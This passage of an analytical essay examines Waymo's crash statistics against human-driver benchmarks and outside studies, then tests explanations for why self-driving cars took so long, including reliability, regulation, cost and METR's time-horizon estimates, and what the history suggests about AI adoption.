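These intervals allow for chance in Waymo's counts but treat the human figures as exact. The serious-injury result is the most impressive but the least certain, because it is based on three crashes, and by chance there could easily have been one or seven. According to Axios Dallas (2026), Waymo calls its robotaxis "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". Their serious-injury rate is about 19 times lower than the human rate, but the interval runs from about 7 to 94 times. For injuries of any kind, their rate is only between five and six times lower.

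The count of three could also rise. Waymo counts an injury as serious only if the police report does, and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. In June 2026 an SUV hit a stopped Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. If three such cases were added, the reduction would still be 90 percent.

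The serious-injury results for single cities are much weaker evidence. Waymo's figure for Atlanta is a 100 percent reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance. A fleet no better than the average driver would have had none about 15 percent of the time.

Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had an estimated 404. It had seven with pedestrians and nine with cyclists, where human drivers would have had 93 and 65. The gap was smaller for rear-end crashes that caused injuries, of which Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and software can do less to prevent them when the car is stationary and the driver behind fails to brake.

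### Building the human benchmark

These results are based on the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which matches the human data to Waymo's by vehicle type, road type and location.

Location matters because crashes are more common in dense city centres, where Waymo does much of its driving. Waymo divides each region into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by its own mileage there:

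benchmark = s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ + … + sₖhₖ

Here s is the share of Waymo's miles in an area and h is the human crash rate in that area. Suppose people have six crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and do 20 percent of their driving in the centre, so their average is 2.8. If Waymo does 70 percent of its driving in the centre, the right benchmark is 4.8. If Waymo's fleet had one crash per million miles, its crash rate would be 79 percent below that benchmark, compared with 64 percent below the human average.

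The adjustment doesn't account for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Human crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo's taxis do more of their driving at night than private cars do, the benchmark understates how often human drivers would crash if they drove the same hours.

Waymo also adjusts for injury crashes that human drivers don't report to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32 percent of all injury crashes. Waymo must tell NHTSA about any crash in which somebody alleges an injury, so to make the rates comparable, it divides the police-reported rate for human drivers by 0.68. Without this adjustment, its calculated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The serious-injury and airbag benchmarks aren't adjusted this way, so they probably understate the human rate.

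Both sides of the comparison leave out freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them to measure its crash rate there. Including them only on the human side would skew the comparison, since freeways have no junctions or pedestrians and generally have fewer crashes per mile. The results therefore can't be used to judge Waymo's freeway driving, the part of its service that California stopped in November 2026.

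### An outside study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that also crash-tests cars, approached the reporting problem differently. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of their crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They did not estimate how many crashes people fail to report.

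Three researchers began with 1,692 reports to NHTSA. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and removing those that were off public roads, under manual control or not really crashes left 736. The researchers judged that a person would probably or possibly have reported only 159 of these, or 22 percent. At least two of the three had to agree on each case. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the 159.

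Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on surface streets in the same regions. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent. Its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower. The results varied widely by city:

| City | Waymo's miles | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference | 95 percent interval |
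|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 131 | −76% | −84% to −66% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 38 | −35% | −58% to −4% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 21 | −71% | −89% to −37% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 1.9 | +3% | −87% to +274% |

The expected numbers and city intervals follow from the study's rates and mileage. With only two crashes in Austin, it is almost impossible to judge how well the cars drove there. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in the city, with 84 percent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

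San Francisco shows the smallest clear improvement in the IIHS study but the largest in Waymo's injury data, at 90 percent. The main reason for the difference is probably that the two use different human drivers for comparison. In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues used drivers from the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo then drove mostly in San Francisco itself. Those drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 6.71 in Waymo's benchmark, which is weighted for dense streets and adjusted to include unreported crashes.

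That is a very large difference, so the exact size of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on the adjustment. But even if we compare the higher of the two figures for Waymo's injury crash rate there, 0.67 per million miles, with the lower figure for people, Waymo's rate is about 47 percent lower. This is only a rough check, because the periods and definitions differ, but it suggests that the adjustment doesn't account for the whole advantage.

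In the study, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than into the back of human-driven cars, though with only 13 such crashes the interval just includes no difference. Rare types of crash are harder to judge. The study's three crashes with cyclists gave Waymo a rate 19 percent above the human one, with an interval from 62 percent below to 269 percent above. Waymo's own, much larger data show 86 percent fewer cyclist injury crashes.

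The researchers had to rely on Waymo for mileage and crash descriptions, so the study isn't fully independent. But it used different assumptions about unreported crashes and a different human benchmark, and still found a large reduction.

### Why the death rate is still uncertain

Waymo's mileage is now close to the 2016 figure of 275 million, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. One death raises the distance needed for the same confidence to 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to 578 million.

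Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars by late August 2026:

- In January 2025, a human driver hit an empty Waymo car from behind in standstill traffic in San Francisco. NBC Bay Area described a fatal collision involving several cars.
- In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of an empty Waymo car that was yielding to a pedestrian, according to the company. Another car then ran over the motorcyclist and drove away, as Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) reported.
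- In August 2026, a driver in Dallas hit a man who was crossing outside a crosswalk and pushed him into a Waymo car coming the other way, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*.

Westword reports that Waymo's cars were not considered at fault in any of these crashes. The first two fall within Waymo's published data and are presumably two of its three crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

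The IIHS study offers a closer comparison for these crashes than the national death rate, which counts people killed on all roads, including freeways. Waymo's data count vehicles in crashes on surface streets. In the IIHS study, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

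Two fatal crashes instead of six is encouraging, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval runs from 96 percent fewer fatal crashes to 21 percent more. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to test its fatal crash rate separately. The deaths alone don't yet prove that its death rate is lower, but the large reduction in serious injuries makes that likely, because many of the same mistakes cause serious injuries and deaths.

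### Insurance claims

Counting crashes regardless of fault avoids arguments about blame, but it doesn't show how often the driverless car caused the harm. Liability claims partly show this, because an insurer generally pays one only when its customer is responsible. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of such claims, which Waymo summarises.

The first study covered 3.8 million miles. It found 76 percent fewer property damage claims than human drivers had, and no bodily injury claims. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, the absence of injury claims over that distance shows only that their true rate is probably below one per 1.3 million miles.

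The second study covered about 25 million miles and found 88 percent fewer property claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. It also compared Waymo with people driving cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which have better safety equipment than older cars. The reductions were almost as large, at 86 and 90 percent, so Waymo's advantage can't come mainly from using newer cars.

### Average, new and attentive drivers

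New drivers crash more often than average, so they are an easier standard to beat. If a new driver had three times the average rate of injury crashes per mile, that driver's rate would be about 17 times Waymo's. A careful driver with half the average rate would still have nearly three times Waymo's rate.

Waymo also uses a more demanding standard called NIEON, a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Nobody drives like this all the time, and no agency records how many miles people drive this way, so researchers can't calculate a crash rate for such a driver. They can only model how the driver would respond in a particular situation.

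On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the road from behind a tall SUV near an elementary school. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, according to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). In Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, Autonomous Vehicle International reported. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. The child reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance, according to the NTSB.

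This is good evidence of fast reactions, but the model starts when the danger appears, and a careful person might already have been driving more slowly past a school. With the same reaction and braking, a car approaching at 15 mph would probably have stopped just before reaching the child. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into the crash within days.

Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. When the software replaced the driver who started the crash, it avoided every crash, partly because it obeys the law and some of those drivers were speeding or running a red light. In the harder test, it replaced the other driver, who had to respond to someone else's mistake, and avoided 82 percent of the crashes. These are Waymo's own simulations of a limited set of crashes, so they are weaker evidence than its record on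 the road. They do help explain why a car that doesn't speed or have a drunk driver would have fewer fatal crashes.

### Objections and replies

Many robotaxis are empty when they crash, so fewer people are at risk of injury. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody aboard. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by 82 percent, the same as injury crashes. The study's numbers support this. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the others, crashes with a known or possible injury would have risen from 21 to about 29, far too few to close the gap with human drivers.

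Driverless taxis also travel empty, adding miles that people driving their own cars would not have driven. In California, Waymo's cars recently drove 1.9 miles for each mile with a passenger. Adjusting for this would reduce the 82 percent advantage in injury crashes to about 66 percent per passenger mile, compared with people driving themselves. Human taxi drivers also drive without passengers, so the adjustment would be smaller in a comparison with taxis.

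Another objection is that robotaxis stop unexpectedly and cause other drivers to hit them. In Denver in August 2026, two drivers said a Waymo car had stopped for no apparent reason before a crash, while the company said it was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver who had been following too closely. Waymo's data include such crashes, and the IIHS study found no sign that other drivers hit its cars from behind unusually often. But Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data on human drivers leave them out too. If a stopped robotaxi makes two other cars collide, neither method counts the crash.

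Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin requested remote assistance near a stopped school bus. A worker in Michigan answered "No" to the car's prompt, and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were out, according to the NTSB. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The event does not count toward Waymo's crash rate, but it could have been one of the company's worst crashes if a child had stepped into the road.

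Finally, Waymo combines results from every version of its software since 2020, so the long-term average is good evidence of the fleet's record but a poor way to detect a new fault. If a faulty update made the cars as dangerous as average drivers for two weeks, at the fleet's pace in the spring of 2026, they would have about 29 injury crashes instead of five, but the overall reduction would fall only from 82 to 80 percent.

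### What other companies publish

Nobody can make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors. US companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, but not how far their cars drive. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage in usable form, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*.

Tesla has announced some mileage totals, such as the million unmonitored miles it had reached by early September 2026. Human drivers in the IIHS study would have had about four police-recorded crashes over that distance, which is enough for a rough test of ordinary crashes. But the test also needs monitored and unmonitored mileage listed separately by month and city, and enough detail about each crash to judge its severity.

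Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide announce ride counts and fleet sizes, but researchers can't calculate crash rates from those figures. NHTSA's reporting rule doesn't cover the companies' driving in China, so American researchers can't look up their crashes there either.

Waymo's results are a poor guide to these companies. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 driverless Cruise crashes that people would probably or possibly have reported to the police. Cruise had claimed a little over five million miles by October 2023. If all of those miles were driverless, its crash rate was about eight per million miles, twice the human rate in the study and six times Waymo's. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for better national data so that regulators can monitor every fleet as it grows. Waymo supports a common reporting standard that would include airbag deployments and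 an injury scale, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record*.

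## Explanations of the delay, tested against the record

Waymo's crash record is good evidence that software can drive on city streets more safely than the average person. Yet the company took about 11 years to open a driverless service to the public, and over five more to reach ten metropolitan areas. Some explanations fit one of these delays much better than the other.

### Two delays

| Date | What Waymo had achieved | Years since the project began |
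|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | One ride with nobody in the driver's seat, on a prepared route | 6 |
| October 2017 | Regular driverless operation, generally with an employee in the back | 8 |
| Summer 2019 | Selected customers rode without a safety driver | 10 |
| October 2020 | A driverless service open to the public | 11 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 paid rides a week in three metropolitan areas | 15 |
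| February 2026 | Service in ten metropolitan areas | 17 |

The first delay, before any system could drive safely without help, ended in October 2017 at the earliest. October 2020 is a safer date, because by then Waymo was willing to let strangers ride alone and talk about their rides. The delay therefore lasted eight to 11 years, or a year or two longer if counted from the Urban Challenge.

The second delay ran from October 2020 to February 2026, and Waymo's service grew slowly for most of that time. It took three years and seven months to reach 50,000 rides a week, then another 22 months to reach 500,000.

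The two delays overlap somewhat. In 2020 Waymo's cars could drive without a safety driver in 50 square miles of Phoenix suburbs, but that did not mean they could do so in San Francisco or on a freeway. Part of the second delay came from continuing the same technical work on harder roads.

### Rare events and the "march of nines"

The most common explanation is that ordinary driving soon became easy and developers spent the remaining years working on rare failures. Prospect reports that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University also blame the many unusual situations on the road.

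Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, gave a more precise version in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called the process a "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, a system that works 99 percent of the time has two, and each further nine takes the same amount of work. Measured per mile, a car with one nine fails every 10 miles and a car with four nines fails every 10,000. If k is the work needed for each nine and w is the total work so far, the distance between failures is

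d = 10^(w/k)

On this explanation, reliability improves exponentially, but the wait is long because driving needs so many "nines", each of which is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. An average American vehicle goes about 301,000 miles between police-reported crashes, which is roughly five and a half nines of reliability per mile.

A demonstration requires far less reliability than driverless service. Karpathy recalled a perfect ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014, which made him think the technology was very close. In the 2015 reporting year, those cars averaged 1,244 miles between disengagements, so a short ride would usually have gone without one.

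The figures in earlier sections allow a rough test of whether each nine took similar effort:

| Period | Miles between failures, start and end | Nines gained | Years per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boss in 2007 to Waymo's test cars in 2015 | 18 to 1,244 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Waymo's test cars, 2015 to 2020 | 1,244 to 29,945 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Cruise's test cars, 2016 to 2020 | 55 to 28,520 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Nvidia's highway system, 2016 to 2020 | 6 to 310 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

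"Failure" means something different in nearly every row. For Boss, it means an occasion when the car might have asked for help, on a course without pedestrians or traffic lights.

Waymo's pace was similar in the two periods, although its effort grew. Its total test mileage alone rose about 70-fold between October 2010 and 2018. Under Karpathy's rule, a company would keep a similar pace if it put in the same effort every year. If Waymo kept a similar pace while its effort multiplied, each nine took more work than the one before. This is unsurprising, because a more reliable car gives engineers fewer failures per mile to study.

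Progress was also much less regular than the averages suggest. Waymo's figure rose fourfold in 2016 and 9 percent in 2017, and by 2025 it was below its 2020 level. Karpathy was unsure whether Tesla gained two nines or three in his five years there, a tenfold difference in the failure rate.

The observed improvement therefore fits an exponential over long periods, but it doesn't support the claim that each added nine of reliability takes the same effort. The record better supports the broader point about reliability. If one in ten disengagements would otherwise have led to a police-reported crash, Waymo's test cars had matched the average vehicle's rate of such crashes by 2020, the year the public service opened. Later problems, such as flooded roads, a citywide power cut and closed freeway lanes, were mostly ones a small fleet would seldom have met.

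### Interaction with people

Another explanation is that a driver has to negotiate with people, by judging whether a pedestrian will step out or a motorist will let a car merge. If so, driverless cars should arrive first where there are few people, and their remaining failures should mostly involve people.

The order in which Waymo entered cities fits the explanation that interacting with other road users was the main difficulty. It began in quiet suburbs and reached dense city centres years later. In 2018 its cars reportedly had trouble with merging and turning, and Uber's software could not track a woman walking across a road. Freeways fit this explanation less well. They have no pedestrians, but Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, five years after rides on suburban streets. The severity of possible crashes apparently mattered too, since a mistake at 65 mph does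 far more damage and a car with a fault can't safely stop in a fast lane.

Ordinary encounters with people no longer seem to be a weakness of self-driving cars. Waymo's cars have had 92 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than its human benchmark, and 96 percent fewer with other vehicles at intersections. The cars still have trouble when people change the rules of the road, such as when a police officer directs traffic by hand, a school bus driver extends the stop arm, or a road crew closes a lane. These encounters are rare, so for the later years this explanation is largely the same as the previous one.

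### Data, simulation and learning methods

A shortage of recorded driving does not by itself explain the delay, because the company with the most miles did not finish first. Tesla's customers drove much farther than any test fleet, but Tesla only began giving rides without an employee aboard in January 2026, more than five years after Waymo opened its driverless service to the public.

A shortage of recorded examples of rare situations is a more plausible explanation. Waymo's cars had driven about 10 million miles on public roads by 2018, so its engineers could expect to have recorded one example of a situation that comes up once in 10 million miles. At the fleet's pace in the spring of 2026, they could expect 20 a year. Simulation did not make up for this shortage in time. Waymo had simulated billions of miles by 2018, but engineers had to think of a situation before they could simulate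 it, and the learned simulators that can generate unfamiliar scenes came years after the first driverless service.

Companies found rare cases mainly by driving more, but they could drive more only once their cars were fairly safe. This helps to explain why growth was slow at first and fast later.

Self-driving cars adopted learning methods in two stages, first deep networks for perception and then end-to-end training, and only the wait for the first can explain the early delay. Before deep networks improved perception, Google's cars detected pedestrians too crudely to drive safely among crowds, which probably ruled out a city service before the mid-2010s. But Waymo's public launch came eight years after the deep-learning advances of 2012, so better perception was not sufficient. End-to-end training came too late to have been necessary for that launch.

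Onboard computing was also a constraint, because the largest networks were too slow or too big to run in a car. Patel pointed out to Karpathy that a language model running in a data centre is not limited in this way. But faster chips would not have fixed the planning problems of 2018, such as the compounding errors of networks that copied human drivers.

The timing of driverless launches favours a technical cause common to the whole industry. Waymo began in 2009 and Tesla was selling its self-driving package by 2016, yet Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese companies all launched or greatly expanded driverless services between 2024 and 2026. Better neural networks and cheaper computing would produce this convergence, but so would engineers changing jobs and latecomers copying what worked, and it isn't possible to tell from the dates which of these was responsible.

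### Regulation and liability

Places with different rules offer something close to a natural experiment.

| Place | Rules | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | In 2018, companies didn't have to apply before testing with a person aboard | Waymo drove without safety drivers from 2017 and opened to the public in 2020 |
| Texas | Fewer restrictions than in many other states | Google gave one driverless ride in 2015; Waymo opened in March 2025, and Tesla dropped its first monitors in January 2026 |
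| California | Separate permits for each stage, and a second regulator for paid rides | Two of Waymo's first three markets, and its largest fleet |
| China | City governments decide where robotaxis may operate | Baidu reached 250,000 driverless rides a week by October 2025 |

Legal permission does not appear to have been the main obstacle. Permissive rules probably helped Waymo start in Arizona, but the company still took three years to go from regular driverless trips there to a public service. In Texas, nearly a decade passed between a single driverless ride and the start of a service. Waymo opened in San Francisco and Los Angeles before Austin, although California had the strictest rules of the three states. Baidu, under a very different legal system, reached 250,000 rides a week within about six months of Waymo.

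Even California's mileage requirement is easy for a serious developer to meet. The state now requires 50,000 test miles for each phase, which fifty cars driving 100 miles a day would cover in ten days.

California's rules did delay companies in some cases. Waymo had to wait for approval in San Diego, and the state did not allow companies to test heavy driverless trucks until April 2026, a year after Aurora began running them in Texas. Local limits could soon matter more, because companies now have cars they want to deploy in large numbers. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a bill in Washington, DC, that would cap each company at 200 vehicles and let the city set how many cars one remote operator may handle. By comparison, Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area in September.

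Liability is harder to test because a company's fear of lawsuits leaves little public record. Losing permits and public trust after its crash hurt Cruise far more than the fines did, which gave every operator a strong reason to move slowly. That caution makes sense only because the cars could still make serious mistakes, so it partly results from the reliability problem.

### The federal limit on cars without controls

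US federal rules mainly affected vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals. According to Automotive Dive, carmakers must certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which assume a human driver and cover features such as mirrors, sun visors and windscreen wipers. Under Part 555, NHTSA can exempt a manufacturer from some of these standards for two or three years, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. A manufacturer that qualifies by showing its vehicle is as safe overall as a compliant one may build up to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year, for up to two years.

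The limit never applied to Waymo's Jaguars and Chrysler minivans, because they have ordinary controls. It therefore can't explain why Waymo took so long.

NHTSA was slow to act on General Motors' petitions for vehicles without manual controls. In 2018 the company asked the agency to exempt an electric car with no steering wheel, gear selector or pedals from parts of 16 safety standards. The agency reviewed the petition for 15 months before asking for public comment, and General Motors withdrew it in late 2020, according to CarSifu's *GM seeks US approval to deploy self-driving vehicles*. A second petition, filed in 2022 for a shuttle called the Origin, was still unanswered when General Motors shelved the vehicle two years later, as Carrier Management (2024) reported. But Cruise, the company's self-driving subsidiary, was still testing with safety drivers in 2019, so quick approval of the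 first petition would have allowed a car without controls before Cruise had software that could safely drive it.

Zoox has a better complaint about regulation, because it had been giving free rides for about ten months before NHTSA granted the exemption that allowed it to charge. The exemption, granted on 30 July 2026, was the first for a passenger vehicle with no manual driving controls. It covers 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Zoox must keep trained remote assistants available at all times, stay off the road in bad weather, and be able to order every vehicle to stop. Its fleet had only 105 vehicles when the exemption was granted, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), so the limit on vehicles was not yet holding it back.

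Tesla has not applied for an exemption for its Cybercab and, according to Axios, is betting that it doesn't need one. NHTSA says individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once it has finished rewriting its standards (*Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). In June it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only software can drive (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). In October it made further proposals, including cyan lights to mark such vehicles. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) points out how well the October proposals suit Tesla.

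Congress has not changed the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year. A House subcommittee advanced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. The bill would set national safety standards, override state laws on automated vehicles and allow cars without manual controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* reports that the vote was 12 to 11 and that a separate draft would raise the limit to 90,000.

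A transport funding bill with rules for driverless commercial vehicles did better in committee, passing 62 to 2 in May, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). But the full House had not voted on it by November, and Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought a vote was unlikely before the new Congress in January.

In its Zoox decision, NHTSA also acknowledged that it has no performance requirements for software that replaces a human driver. For most of the period, federal standards specified a driverless car's pedals and mirrors but not how well it had to drive. A new three-year, $5 million project is meant to help develop the first performance requirements.

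### Cost

Karpathy thinks robotaxis are still rare because they are uneconomical, given the price of the cars, their upkeep and the staff who support them. This can't explain the first delay, because before 2017 nobody had a car that could regularly drive without a human, at any price. Apple failed to produce one despite having more money than almost any company in the world.

The cost of hardware is also less of an obstacle for a taxi than it seems. Suppose sensors and computers add $100,000 to the price of a car that lasts 300,000 miles, or 33 cents a mile. A human driver who earns $25 an hour and averages 15 mph costs $1.67 a mile. The equipment would pay for itself after 60,000 miles if the company could do without the driver.

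Karpathy suspects that companies have only moved the driver out of sight, to "teleoperation centers", although he said he had no specific knowledge of Waymo's. The California figures make that doubtful. If each of Waymo's 161,824 stops for remote assistance there in the third quarter of 2026 took two minutes of a worker's time, two or three people on duty at all times could have handled the average load. At ten minutes each, it would have taken about 12 people. A company needs more staff than that to cover busy periods, other calls and stranded cars, but far fewer than one per car.

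The much larger cost is what a company pays for before and around the ride, such as research, mapping, depots and a fleet that drives nearly half its miles empty. Alphabet's Other Bets division lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Waymo gave 700,000 rides a week that quarter, which is probably a high estimate, the loss comes to about $225 per ride. This figure shows how much money a company must be willing to lose, but it isn't the loss on one extra trip, because the division includes other businesses and much of Waymo's share presumably paid for development and new cities.

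Cost explains which companies stayed better than it explains when the technology worked. Ford and General Motors stopped funding their robotaxi projects when profits looked distant, while Alphabet kept funding Waymo. Cost also limited how many cars and depots Waymo could add each year during the second delay.

### How fast other fields improved

METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put driving on the same scale as other tasks in July 2025. Its measure is the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* derives a horizon for Tesla's supervised software from the logs that owners upload to a volunteer website:

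1. Take the average distance between disengagements for each software version, leaving out versions with few city or highway miles.
2. Give city and highway miles equal weight, and convert them to time at 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways.
3. Multiply the result by ln 2, or about 0.69.

The last step assumes a constant failure rate. If a car drives k minutes between disengagements on average, its chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). The horizon is the time at which that chance is one half, or k × ln 2. A car that disengages every 60 miles on average, with half of those miles in a city, drives 90 minutes between disengagements, so its horizon is about 62 minutes.

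METR found that Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months. On software, mathematics and science tests, AI systems' horizons were doubling every two to six months. Over two years, Tesla's horizon would grow by a factor of 2.3 at that pace, while one that doubled every four months would grow by a factor of 64.

The Tesla estimate is noisy. METR warns that drivers may use the software only where they expect it to work well, and that any single result in the study is uncertain. METR considers it a more serious problem that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but did not publish the data needed for a comparison. The estimate therefore describes one company's supervised product, not the best driving software. It also implies slower progress than Karpathy recalled. His two nines in five years would be about 1.3 doublings a year, though his nines and METR's disengagements may measure different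 things.

A 50 percent success rate is too low for a taxi service, because the car would need help on half its trips. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, calculates that requiring 99 percent success instead of 50 shortens the horizon for software tasks about 100-fold, and cites autonomous vehicles as the classic case where such reliability matters. If the failure rate is constant, as METR assumes for driving, the reduction is 69-fold. The car with a 62-minute horizon at 50 percent success could drive for only 54 seconds with a 99 percent chance of not needing help.

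Because that ratio is fixed, the two horizons grow at the same rate. The 50 percent measure is therefore accurate about how fast a car is improving but misleading about how close it is to being ready. An average American vehicle driven at 30 mph has a 50 percent horizon of nearly 7,000 hours, counting police-reported crashes as failures. Growing from a one-hour horizon to that level takes almost 13 doublings, which is 21 years at Tesla's pace but just over four years at a doubling every four months. If only one disengagement in ten would have led to a crash, the wait at Tesla's pace falls to about 16 years. Self-driving cars took so long both because they improved slowly, at least at Tesla, and because they needed such a large improvement to match human drivers.

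METR has kept updating its software results, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last revised in May 2026, gives no newer figure for driving. By then METR was warning that its tests could not reliably measure software horizons above 16 hours. METR still doesn't report a 99 percent horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

At 0.6 doublings a year, Tesla's software would have improved by about a quarter between July 2025 and January 2026, when the company began removing monitors from its Austin cars. Either the taxis' software improved faster than the rate estimated from owners' logs, or operating in a small, well-prepared area compensated for the slow improvement, or Tesla accepted more risk.

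### Driving as a model for slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses self-driving cars as a case study in its argument that AI will take decades to transform the economy. It describes a loop in which better software lets cars drive in more realistic conditions, producing better data that improves the software. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, went through a similar loop in a few hours. Cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much larger each round could be than the last.

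Waymo's history fits this description closely, because the company expanded in small stages and stayed at most of them for a year or more.

The history fits less well with another part of their argument, that people and organisations are slow to change their habits. Customers started using robotaxis quickly once they were available, and Waymo's rides grew tenfold in under two years. But adoption has barely begun on a national scale. In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars were driving about one in every 16,000 miles that Americans travel by road. Karpathy similarly objects to saying that self-driving "took a decade", because most people still need a driving licence.

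The usual reply is that software work lacks the features that delayed self-driving cars. Testing a program costs little, and it can try again after a mistake, which a car that has hit someone can't do. If an attempt succeeds half the time and a test can detect success, seven attempts give a 99 percent chance of at least one success. A finished program can also go out to millions of users at once, whereas Waymo has to buy and maintain more cars to serve more passengers at the same time. Karpathy agreed with Patel on this last point and said that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical.

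Patel added that much of the work on self-driving cars went into perception and common sense, which today's general models already have. On this view, moving AI into a new job should be like expanding a robotaxi service to another city, which now takes months. Karpathy doubted that general models provide so much without further work. Waymo's use of Gemini to interpret unusual scenes partly supports Patel's argument, although Waymo still combines it with other components.

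Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* suggests further replies that supporters of fast progress might make. Developers can improve coding systems in a laboratory without waiting for field trials, an AI system might adapt to a workplace rather than the workplace adapting to it, and firms that adopt early could drive out cautious ones. Robotaxis so far offer little support for the claim about early adopters, since Cruise tried to expand quickly and closed, while the slower Waymo survived.

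How much retries help depends largely on how good the tests are. If a test wrongly passes one bad program in ten, and half of all attempts are bad, then about 9 percent of the programs that pass are faulty, however many attempts the system makes. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to detect the doctor's diagnosis, much as a driving network can learn to brake when the dashboard brake light comes on. Karpathy argues that important software needs reliability as much as a car does, since one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data. Retries and quick tests should speed up work where a failed attempt is harmless and easy to spot, but they help much less where people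 notice a failure only after it does damage.
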